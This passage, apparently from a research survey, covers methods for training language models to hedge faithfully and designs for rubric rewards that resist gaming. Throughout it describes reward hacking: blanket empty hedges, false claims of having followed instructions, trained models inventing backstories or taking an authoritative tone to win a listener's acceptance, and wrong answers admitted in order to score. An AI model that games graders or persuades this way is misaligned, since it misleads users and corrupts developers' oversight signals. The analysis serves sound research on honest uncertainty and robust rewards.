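4. Look up a phrase for that confidence in a fixed table, which runs from "impossible" for 10% or less, through "possible" for 40–55%, to "certain" for more than 90%.
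5. Add the phrase to the answer. Another language model can weave it into the sentence, or a program can attach it at the end ("It is likely.").

Suppose seven of the ten answers name Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania and three name Nouadhibou. Each Nouakchott answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and it is rewritten as "It is likely that the capital is Nouakchott." Each Nouadhibou answer agrees with two of the other nine and is hedged with "unlikely". Choosing these hedges doesn't require knowing which city is right. The model then trains on all ten answers, so it should keep giving the two answers in about the same proportions while learning to hedge them differently.

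The table shows the results on new questions from the same dataset. The measure is cMFG, which averages faithfulness over levels of internal confidence.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, hedge woven in | FUT, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

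OLMo 2 13B scored almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions (0.76 and 0.77). However, a model that hedged every answer at 50% could score about 0.75 on this measure, so these averages don't show how closely OLMo's phrases follow its confidence.

The scores also depend on a judge that interprets the phrases according to the table. When the researchers replaced the nine phrases with others, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", and made the same replacements in the judge's examples, the score rose slightly to 0.80. This shows that a model can learn a different table, but not that readers would understand it equally well. The original table has some support because the researchers based it on a review of how people interpret such phrases.

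The phrases at the bottom of the table are a bigger problem. After training, OLMo 2 13B called 33.9% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20.3% "almost impossible". If ten samples name ten different film directors, each one has an estimated confidence of zero, so the model learns to write "It is impossible that Bryan Elsley was the director." But the samples show only that the model doesn't know who directed the film. A reader could take the sentence as firm evidence against Elsley, when "I don't know, but it may have been Bryan Elsley" would be closer to the truth.

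The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so the accuracy figures don't penalise an answer that puts "It is impossible that" before the correct name. By this standard, the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets of questions.

FUT has no reward for the model to game, but it trains the model to copy any errors in the confidence estimates. If all ten samples name Nouadhibou, the training answer becomes "It is certain that the capital is Nouadhibou." Fine-tuning would then add a strengthener to the model's mistake. The researchers acknowledge that a model can still be confidently wrong after FUT. They think earlier training should make a model's beliefs accurate, and FUT should only teach the model to report them.

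### Correcting the confidence before choosing the words

Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration (RALC), by Yeh and colleagues, rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. It also uses correctness labels, so it can adjust for a model whose sampled answers agree with each other more often than they are correct.

In the version that worked best, the model answers a question 20 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. If 14 answers fall into the largest group, the starting confidence is a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6, which has a mean μ of 0.70. RALC then corrects the mean with a method called Platt scaling:

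μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) = ln(μ / (1 − μ)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fitted w and b to questions with known answers. If w were 1 and b were −1, a mean of 0.70 would become 0.46.

The program then searches the lexicon of hedges, in which each phrase has its own Beta distribution. It selects the 30 phrases whose means are closest to 0.46, keeps the 5 whose full distributions match best, and gives them to a language model that rewrites the answer. FUT would assign the same phrase to every answer with 70% agreement, while RALC offers several and tries to account for how much readers disagree about each one.

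Yeh and colleagues tested this version of RALC on five models and three sets of questions, using 30% of each set for fitting and the rest for testing. Calibration error in the rewritten answers fell by an average of 50% on academic subjects, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on common misconceptions. A correction fitted to the misconception questions reduced the error on academic questions by 62%, more than a correction fitted to the academic questions themselves. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to a stronger and more consistent bias in the misconception questions, which produced a more decisive correction. Much of the improvement may therefore come from shifting confidence in the same direction on most answers.

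Platt scaling can't separate answers that start with the same confidence. If samples agree as strongly on a mistake as on a right answer, both get the same new mean. If agreement doesn't predict correctness at all, the best fit has w = 0, which amounts to blanket hedging.

RALC also depends on simulated readers. The same three small language models rated the phrases for the lexicon and the rewritten answers in the test, so a phrase that they misread in the same way both times would look well chosen. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected. This is a useful check, but it doesn't test whether people make better decisions with the rewritten answers.

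Another weakness of the attempt to match readers' disagreement is that the level of agreement the program selects for depends on how many answers the researchers sampled. In the version based on 20 samples, α + β is always 20, because the two parameters add up to the number of samples. With 40 samples, the program would favour phrases on which readers agree more, even if the readers were the same.

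### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Reinforcement learning can reward faithfulness directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first use a method they call RLMF to train a model to state a numerical confidence for each sentence. They then have another model turn the numbers into words.

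During training, the model writes 32 answers to each question. Agreement among these answers is used to estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence, and the reward is higher when the stated confidence is close to this estimate. The reward also depends on correctness, calibration against the truth and format. As in other forms of GRPO, training reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

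RLMF adds a test of self-judgment. The model predicts what share of its sentences have a stated confidence within 0.1 of its internal confidence. If F_pred is the prediction and F_gold the actual share, the quality of the judgment is:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When an answer is more faithful than the group average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers are each 0.2 above average, and 80% of the sentences in each are faithful. If the model predicts 80% for one and 30% for the other, Z is 1 and 0.75, so their advantages become 0.40 and 0.35. Answers below the average get no multiplier, so the model can't gain by writing an unfaithful answer and correctly predicting that it is unfaithful.

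In this example, a prediction that is wrong by 50 points reduces the answer's boosted advantage by only an eighth. The multiplier's bigger effect is to nearly double the weight of almost every answer with above-average faithfulness. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning in the table below therefore doesn't show whether the gain comes from better self-judgment or from this extra weight.

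The figures are averages over ten sets of tasks. The faithfulness measure is cMFG*, a revised version of cMFG, and the Brier score compares the model's internal confidence with correctness.

| Model | Training | cMFG* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
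| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | FUT | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure matches the results for Qwen3-8B, which had a cMFG* of 0.83 with RLMF and 0.51 with standard training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about 9%. Standard training left Qwen3-8B slightly less faithful than before training, because its scores fell sharply on several unfamiliar tasks. On the trivia questions used for training, the difference was much smaller, with 0.85 for RLMF and 0.75 for standard training.

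The researchers also say that RLMF generalises widely after training on a single dataset, but only the reinforcement learning used a single dataset. They first fine-tuned each model to use the required format, with 200 questions from each of the ten tasks in the evaluation. Those examples included confidence scores based on agreement between samples, so the model had already been trained on the kind of confidence it should state on every task.

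The choice of training questions also mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues selected 2,000 questions, half where the model rated its own faithfulness highest and half where it rated it lowest. When they chose them at random instead, Qwen3-8B still reached a cMFG* of 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%. A developer who looked only at faithfulness would have seen a large improvement over the original model, which scored 0.54 but answered correctly more than twice as often.

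#### Who designed the measure

Liu and colleagues proposed cMFG* in the same paper as RLMF, and one of them, Gal Yona, also co-wrote the paper that introduced cMFG. They had good reason to revise cMFG, which is sensitive to how a model's internal confidence is distributed. But cMFG* measures the same match between stated and internal confidence that RLMF trains for, and both estimate internal confidence from agreement between samples. A high cMFG* score therefore shows that the training met its target, without independently showing that the target is useful to readers.

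The Brier scores provide a partial check, with mixed results. Qwen3-8B's score improved from 0.31 to 0.19. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.26 after RLMF, worse than after standard reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy was 41%, so a reader who ignored its confidence and gave every answer a 41% chance of being right would do slightly better, scoring about 0.24. The two models are almost equally faithful after RLMF, but Llama's internal confidence is a much worse predictor of whether its answers are correct.

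A model could also exploit the way RLMF estimates internal confidence from agreement among sampled answers. It could become more faithful by changing its answers to fit its stated confidence, rather than changing its stated confidence to fit its answers. If it always answered Nouadhibou with 100% confidence, its samples would agree perfectly and it would count as faithful. The rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this, and accuracy rose in both runs in the table, but the developer can only use these rewards where it has reference answers.

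#### Turning the numbers into words

In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the answer, a choice of hedges suited to each sentence's confidence, and instructions about style or audience. It then rewrites the answer as ordinary prose. The faithfulness score changed little, falling from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and staying at 0.83 for Qwen. A developer can change the hedges for a new audience without retraining the model.

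Human raters preferred these rewrites to FUT's answers 98% of the time for naturalness and 95% for helpfulness. The margin was probably so wide because FUT's answers are repetitive, with nearly every sentence beginning "It is likely that" or something similar. The raters judged how the answers read, so their preferences don't show whether the hedges help people find errors.

### Training a model to persuade only when it is right

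None of these methods uses a reader's decisions as the training signal, but two papers from 2024 do. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on whether a simulated listener accepts its answers. The model scores best in training when the listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions and had Mistral-7B write ten answers to each. A second copy of Mistral-7B played the listener and gave the probability that it would accept each answer. It had instructions to ignore its own knowledge but didn't follow them well, so the researchers replaced the answer itself with a placeholder. This forced the listener to rely mainly on how the rest of the response sounded. They then paired responses to the same question and ranked them by outcome:

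1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

Direct preference optimisation used about 14,000 pairs. If we give the ranking's three levels 2, 1 and 0 points, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p on average when the listener accepts it and 2 − p when the listener rejects it. Sounding confident therefore scores higher only if p is above two thirds. The ranking doesn't fix the exact threshold, but it does make the model lean towards caution.

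LACIE's reward makes use of a bias against hedging that is harmful elsewhere. When a grader simply gives hedged answers lower scores, a model learns to stop hedging. LACIE rewards the model when the listener rejects a wrong answer, so if the listener is biased toward rejecting hedged answers, the model learns to hedge the wrong ones.

Training with LACIE's simulated listener raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B, while training on correctness alone gave 0.58 and 0.65. The listener added little for the chat version of Llama3-8B, where LACIE reached 0.72 and training on correctness alone reached 0.71. After training, Mistral-7B also declined 25.3% of questions, up from 0.8%, although no training example contained a refusal. The original model had been much less accurate on the questions that the trained models declined.

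The researchers then showed answers from Mistral-7B to five people and excluded any questions to which they knew the answer.

| What people did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, and the share of good decisions rose from 52% to 69%. These results are more direct evidence that readers benefit than a faithfulness score is, but they come from five people and fewer than 80 answers from each model.

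A model trained this way can use anything that sways the listener, including tone and detail. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model gave more details and sometimes took an authoritative tone when it was right. In one correct answer about Pearl Harbor, it claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Invented evidence would work equally well. Even without this training, models made up backstories, such as having seen a film at the cinema. The reward checks only the short final answer, so a false backstory is not penalized when that answer is right and may help the listener accept it.

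The model may also learn cues that work on Mistral-7B but not on people, though the human test suggests that much of what it learned carries over. However, a real reader can recognise a familiar name or find the tone off-putting. The listener never saw the answer, so the model could not learn from it how people react to a familiar name.

### Scoring a reader's forecast

Acceptance has only two outcomes, so it can't teach a model to distinguish a 70% chance from a 95% chance. Band, Li and colleagues use a finer signal in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). A model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

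If the paragraph leads the reader to give Nouakchott 70% and Nouadhibou 30%, the model's reward is ln(0.7), or −0.36, because Nouakchott is correct. The logarithmic reward is based on the reader's forecast instead of the model's stated confidence, so the model does best when its text leads the reader to the true probabilities. This also encourages the model to mention plausible alternatives, which "I'm not sure" alone would leave out.

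The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled several paragraphs on the same topic from the model and had Claude 2 summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. The model learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model based on how well the reader's forecasts matched the correct answers. This lets the model learn that a claim it makes consistently is often wrong. FUT later used agreement between samples in a similar way, but without the second stage.

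Using people to read every forecast would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a substitute reader made of two language models. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. These probabilities were calculated separately, so they could add up to more than 1. A paragraph could then make several incompatible answers seem very likely and earn a high score whichever one was right. To prevent this, the researchers penalised totals other than 1. A second penalty kept the forecasting model's text close to what it wrote after the first stage, to limit over-optimisation against the substitute.

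Simulated and human readers both made much better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a model trained only to be factual, with equal or better accuracy. Their forecasts also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model wasn't using one hedge for everything. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The simulated and human results matched closely, which is good evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit the simulated reader.

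It is weaker evidence about verbal hedges, because the model often stated its confidence as a number. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence to one claim about his teams and 50% to another. Extracting these figures is much easier than deciding what probability the word "probably" expresses. The same paragraph included statements too vague to score, such as the claim that Byrne has had a profound effect on Formula 1.

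Vagueness can also raise some scores. When Band and colleagues checked biographies claim by claim, even the model from the first stage was more accurate than the one trained for factuality. They attribute this to claims that were correct but less precise. The forecasting reward discourages vagueness about whatever the reader will be asked, since a reader who learns nothing can't make a good forecast. But each training paragraph came with only one question, so the model could be vague about everything else without losing reward.

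The researchers define linguistic calibration relative to a particular reader, so a model's use of "likely" can be calibrated for one person and too cautious for another. Training with a single substitute reader fits the model's wording to the interpretations that reader learned.

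## How a rubric can reward informative uncertainty

The criterion "acknowledges uncertainty" gives the same credit for a warning about a real error as for "I may be wrong" at the end of a correct answer. Developers can make the criterion stricter and, where they know the right answer, make the credit depend on whether the model's answer matches it.

### Rewriting "acknowledges uncertainty"

Suppose a user asks an AI agent with web search when the last ferry leaves an island on Sundays in October. The answer is 17:30, but the agent may find the summer timetable, which lists 19:00. The rubric gives 0.3 points for expressing uncertainty, the weight that Gunjal and colleagues assign to optional criteria. The table shows how a developer could tighten the criterion and what an empty hedge would still earn.

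| What the answer must do | Cheapest hedge that passes | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty | "I may be wrong." | 0.3 every time |
| Name the claim in doubt | "I'm not sure about the departure time." | 0.3 every time |
| Also give the reason | "... because timetables can change." | 0.3 every time |
| Also say what would settle it | "... Check with the operator." | 0.3 every time |
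| The same, with credit that depends on the outcome | The same | 0.3 if the claim is wrong, −0.2 if it is right |

Naming the uncertain claim shows readers of a long answer what to check. But a model can call its main claim uncertain every time, or hedge a trivial claim that it has no reason to doubt.

A rubric that asks for a reason rules out a bare "I'm not sure", but an agent could still satisfy it with "timetables can change", which is true of every timetable. A stricter rubric would require a fact from the agent's own search, such as "the only timetable I found is from last year", which a judge could check against the search record. The agent could still earn the credit by not looking for the current timetable.

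Advice about what would settle the question is just as easy to reuse, since "check with the operator" fits almost any travel question. The criterion should require the agent to name a particular source and explain why it couldn't use it. If the current timetable was one click away, the agent should have opened it instead of hedging.

When credit depends on the outcome, adding an empty hedge to every answer no longer reliably earns points. A model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.05 points per answer by hedging everything and gain 0.09 by hedging only its wrong answers. At 50% accuracy, hedging everything would still earn 0.05 points per answer, but hedging only the wrong answers would earn 0.15. The earlier requirements remain useful because the judge must identify which claim a hedge covers before it can check that claim.

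A criterion with several parts also gives the judge more chances to be lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 32.9% of the cases where a training judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. A developer could have the judge check each part separately and give credit only if the answer satisfies all of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support for this. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward under the ordinary rubric, but lowered it by 0.3 points when the researchers grouped the criteria so that they had to be met together. Putting all the criteria in one group was too strict, however. In about two thirds of the sets of answers sampled during training, every answer received the same reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. Partial credit within smaller groups worked about as well as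 all-or-nothing credit.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for loopholes in a rubric. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

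On nine sets of paired answers, the final rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The researchers didn't test hedging. Their method examines one answer at a time, so it could reveal that "I may be wrong" satisfies a weak criterion, but it couldn't easily detect blanket hedging, which is visible only across many answers.

### Choosing among four answers

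Suppose the agent has written four candidate answers to the ferry question, and a rubric decides which one the user sees. The rubric scores each answer from 0 to 1 on grounding (how well the agent's sources support it) and on economy (how few tool calls the agent made). It then adds a credit for how the answer handles uncertainty. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The agent found 17:30 in the current timetable after four tool calls. It found 19:00 after one call, on a genuine page for the wrong season. Each of the last three columns shows a way to give credit for uncertainty.

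| Answer | Grounding | Economy | Fixed bonus for hedging | Outcome-based credit for hedging | Outcome-based credit for plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Right, hedged | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

The total score is:

score = w_G · grounding + w_E · economy + uncertainty credit

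Here w_G and w_E are the weights for grounding and economy. The next table shows the winner and its score for three choices of weights.

| w_G, w_E | Fixed bonus for hedging | Outcome-based credit for hedging | Outcome-based credit for plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | Right, hedged (1.08) | Wrong, hedged (0.95) | Right, plain (0.98) |
| 0.4, 0.6 | Wrong, hedged (1.10) | Wrong, hedged (1.10) | Right, plain (0.86) |
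| 0.2, 0.8 | Wrong, hedged (1.20) | Wrong, hedged (1.20) | Wrong, hedged (0.90) |

With the fixed bonus, a hedged answer always scores 0.3 higher than the same answer without the hedge. The weights only determine whether the highest-scoring hedged answer is right or wrong.

Outcome-based credit for hedging does even worse with the first set of weights. It discourages the hedge on 17:30 and encourages the hedge on 19:00, as intended, but the 0.3 points for a hedged error raise that answer's score to 0.95, above the 0.78 for the plain right answer. Some calibration rewards also let a model gain by answering wrongly on purpose and admitting it. In this example, the plain right answer would score higher only if grounding carried more than 89% of the weight.

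A developer can avoid this by moving the credit to plain wording. Hedging still lowers a right answer's score by 0.2 and raises a wrong answer's by 0.3, so the incentive to hedge is unchanged. But this part of the score can no longer favour a wrong answer over a right one. With the first set of weights, the four answers score 0.98, 0.78, 0.35 and 0.65 in the order of the table. The resulting ranking matches Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking.

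Two yes-or-no criteria are enough to produce this credit. The first gives 0.3 points unless the answer states a wrong claim without a hedge, and the second gives 0.2 points if the answer states the right claim without a hedge. An unhedged right answer then earns 0.5, a hedged answer earns 0.3 whether right or wrong, and an unhedged wrong answer earns nothing. To keep "I may be wrong" from protecting an error, the first criterion should count a hedge only if it identifies the uncertain claim, gives a specific reason for the doubt and includes what would settle it.

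Even this version gives the wrong answer the highest score when economy has a weight of 0.8, because the agent saved three tool calls by stopping too early. The rubric could give credit for economy only when the evidence supports the answer. The hedged 19:00 answer would then fall from 0.90 to 0.10, and the plain 17:30 answer would score highest, at 0.78.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, have a more general way to stop minor qualities from outweighing essential ones. Their reward model, ReVeR, divides the criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100:

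S = (number of hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 · number of principles)

The principles add less than one point in total, so they only affect the ranking of answers that meet the same number of hard rules. If the correct departure time were a hard rule, an answer of 19:00 couldn't outscore an otherwise similar answer with the correct time, 17:30, by being more concise or better worded. But when all the answers to a prompt meet the same number of hard rules, GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, so a badly written principle about uncertainty could still train a model to hedge everything.

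### When the judge is wrong

Outcome-based credit requires a judge that can tell whether a claim is right. The 60% threshold for a cost of 0.2 and a gain of 0.3 assumes a perfect judge, and it rises if the judge misjudges right and wrong answers equally often. But the two kinds of mistake push the threshold in opposite directions. If a judge marks right answers as wrong with probability e_R and wrong answers as right with probability e_W, hedging pays when:

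p < (0.6 − e_W) / (1 − e_R − e_W)

| Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Hedging pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 75% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0% | 40% | 33% |

If the judge mostly accepts wrong answers, errors discourage hedging, because the model can state more of its mistakes plainly without losing points.

Rubric judges seem to err mostly by giving credit when they shouldn't. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of three leading models, and the judges agreed with it on 62% to 93% of criteria. The weakest judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its medical verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%.

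The imbalance was also large for medical answers in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). After 600 steps of ordinary rubric training, a stronger judge rejected 51.3% of the criteria for Qwen3-8B's answers, and the training judge had accepted about four fifths of those. If a judge accepted wrong claims that often, even an answer certain to be wrong would pass about 80% of the time, and the model would do best never to hedge.

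These judges checked whether answers met rubric criteria, which often isn't the same as checking whether a claim is true. The model had also learned over 600 steps what the training judge would accept. So the exact rates may not carry over to hedging, but a developer shouldn't assume that judge errors will make a model too cautious.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has a 68% chance of passing. Raising the reward for hedging an answer marked wrong from 0.3 to 0.425, while keeping the penalty for hedging one marked right at 0.2, moves the threshold for hedging back to a 60% chance of being right.

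The developer would have to repeat this measurement during training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of the newly credited medical criteria were rejected by all three reference models. With a weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A hedge can also affect the verdict. In the EMBER benchmark, GPT-4o accepted only 73.7% of right answers that contained a hedge. If the rubric gave outcome-based credit for hedging, that acceptance rate would reduce the average penalty for hedging a right answer from 0.2 points to 0.07. A developer can avoid this by removing the hedge before the judge checks the claim. Giving the credit to plain wording also works, because every hedged answer then receives the same uncertainty credit whatever the verdict.

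### Remedies and their evidence

Researchers have tested a few corrections on hedging itself. The discount in *ClaimDiff-RL* halved the number of hedges in image captions, and Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging from several reward models. Neither study tested whether a model's hedges became better signs of error after training. The evidence for precision criteria, random omission of criteria and judges with tools comes from other kinds of rubric hacking, so we can only infer how they would affect hedging.

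#### Judges that check with tools

ReVeR's judge can write and run short programs. In one example from Liu and Wang, the instructions required at least 15 uses of the letter p. The judge's program counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and the judge preferred the right answer in all six runs. A judge that only read the answers preferred the wrong one every time.

Training against that kind of judge also taught the model something similar to an empty hedge, which was to end answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions. It made this claim in 56 of 541 answers, compared with 1 before training, while its average score on an instruction-following test fell from 77.0 to 73.8. Models trained with ReVeR each made at most two such claims. But a model trained with another judge that lacked tools made only one, so the lack of tools can't be the whole explanation.

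A judge may credit statements about the answer, such as a claim of compliance or "I may be wrong", without checking them. ReVeR's programs check properties of the text, such as its length, but can't verify facts such as a ferry's departure time. To check a hedged claim, a judge would need a search tool or a database with better sources than the model's.

#### Criteria that penalise unneeded content

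Ordinary rubric rewards measure how much of the required content an answer covers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a measure of how much of the answer was worth including. They split the answer into units of about one sentence, and count a unit only if it is both necessary and factually correct. Precision P is the share of units that count, and recall R is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the answer meets. The reward combines them:

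F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

A high value of one can't fully make up for a low value of the other. Setting β above 1 gives recall more weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
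| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Coverage and precision (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be needed and every claim to be correct, with nothing "overconfident". They had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's preference, perhaps because a long answer could make up for failing them by meeting many other criteria. A general criterion about honest uncertainty could be just as easy to outweigh.

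The precision reward would penalize an unneeded "I may be wrong": adding it to an answer with ten useful sentences would reduce precision from 1 to 0.91. But adding "probably" to an existing sentence doesn't change the count, so the reward would mainly discourage separate disclaimers. And if the rubric still included "acknowledges uncertainty", the judge might count the disclaimer as necessary for satisfying that criterion. The judge is instructed to treat criteria about hedging as properties of the whole answer, which partly prevents this.

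The method doesn't reward a well-placed hedge on an error either. The fact-checking judge is told that a word such as "may" still asserts a real effect and "does not lower the bar". A wrong claim therefore fails whether or not it is hedged this way, which removes an easy way to protect errors. A developer who wants informative hedges would still have to add outcome-based credit.

Necessity is also harder to judge than correctness. The training judge's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with those of three leading models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. Some useful warnings might therefore lose points, although GPT-5.4's average safety rating was higher with the precision reward (6.06 out of 7) than with the coverage reward (4.98).

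#### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion for points. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Yang and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific prompts. For Qwen3-8B, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on scientific ones. Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

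The method would probably slow the growth of empty hedging without stopping it. If a rubric always rewards a hedge and never penalizes one, hedging remains the best policy even when that criterion is ignored half the time. Yang and colleagues' own analysis supports this. Before GRPO rescales the scores, dropout multiplies the expected advantage of every answer by the same factor and otherwise adds only noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion.

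Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. In the NASDAQ example from Fu and colleagues, two criteria gave credit for admitting that the request was impractical. Dropping each independently with a 50% chance would remove both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which would remove both 50% of the time. In six comparisons across three model sizes, it raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

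The results for criteria labelled "limitation" come closest to a test of uncertainty, though explaining a limitation isn't the same as hedging a doubtful claim. When dropout removed about half of the rubric, the share of these criteria that the stronger judge accepted rose from 52.4% to 64.8% for Qwen3-8B but fell slightly, from 51.0% to 50.5%, for the 4-billion-parameter model.

#### Auditing hedges in batches

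A developer can detect blanket hedging by regularly testing the model on questions with known answers and comparing how often its hedged and unhedged answers are right. Researchers have used this comparison to study finished models, as in *Wrong with Confidence*. The studies of rubric training described above don't use the comparison to correct the reward.

The batch has to be fairly large. Suppose a model hedges 100 of its 200 answers, and 50 of the hedged answers and 70 of the plain ones are correct. The difference in accuracy is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33. With 20 answers in each group and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about −10 to 50, so the hedges might carry no information.

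The developer should also make the comparison within each topic, to catch a model that hedges based on the topic. If the difference disappears within topics, the developer could remove the credit for hedging or check whether the judge has started giving it too easily. The audit questions should stay out of training, or the model may learn to hedge correctly only on those questions.

An audit shows whether the hedges in a batch of answers are informative overall, but not which ones are empty. It would be a poor reward on its own because every answer in the batch would get the same score. It is better suited to checking and adjusting a reward that scores each answer separately.

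### Questions without a checkable answer

Suppose a user asks whether the ferry company will still run a Sunday service next winter. Nobody can check the answer yet, so credit for a hedge has to depend on evidence or on the model's internal confidence.

When the judge has the evidence, the rubric can reward wording that is as strong as the sources allow. If the company has announced a review of the route, "the service may continue" fits better than "the service will continue". If it has already published next winter's timetable, a hedge deserves little or no credit. The judge can also check whether the agent's stated reason for doubt is real, which makes generic warnings harder to reuse.

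Under the fact-checking instructions in *Eat Your Precision*, the judge marks a claim as "uncertain" if it can't confirm the claim at the strength stated. A rubric could use this verdict to reward hedges on uncertain claims and penalise hedges on claims that the judge can confirm. But the model might then learn to hedge claims that the judge lacks the information to confirm. Giving the judge a search tool would reduce this problem, although the judge might then penalise an honest hedge because it had found a page that the model never saw.

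A developer can estimate a model's internal confidence without an outside source by checking how often its answers to the same prompt agree. Ryu et al. and Yang et al. both generate 16 answers to each prompt during training, so a developer with a similar set-up wouldn't need to generate more. If 8 of the 16 predict that the service will continue, "may" matches the model's confidence better than "will".

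Credit based on agreement among a model's answers would reward the model for sounding certain about a mistake it makes every time. Disagreement also doesn't always indicate doubt. If 16 answers recommend 16 different restaurants, the model may know of many good ones. This kind of credit is therefore better suited to factual claims and predictions than to recommendations.

Evidence and internal confidence can also conflict. If all 16 answers predict that the service will continue but none has a source for it, the lack of evidence is a reason to hedge despite the agreement. Evidence should usually take priority, since the reader can inspect it. If the answers disagree even though the company has published a clear timetable, the agent should search again before it hedges.

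The answers to some of these questions can be checked later. Once the winter timetable comes out, the developer can add the saved predictions to a batch audit and see whether those that used "may" were wrong more often than those that used "will".
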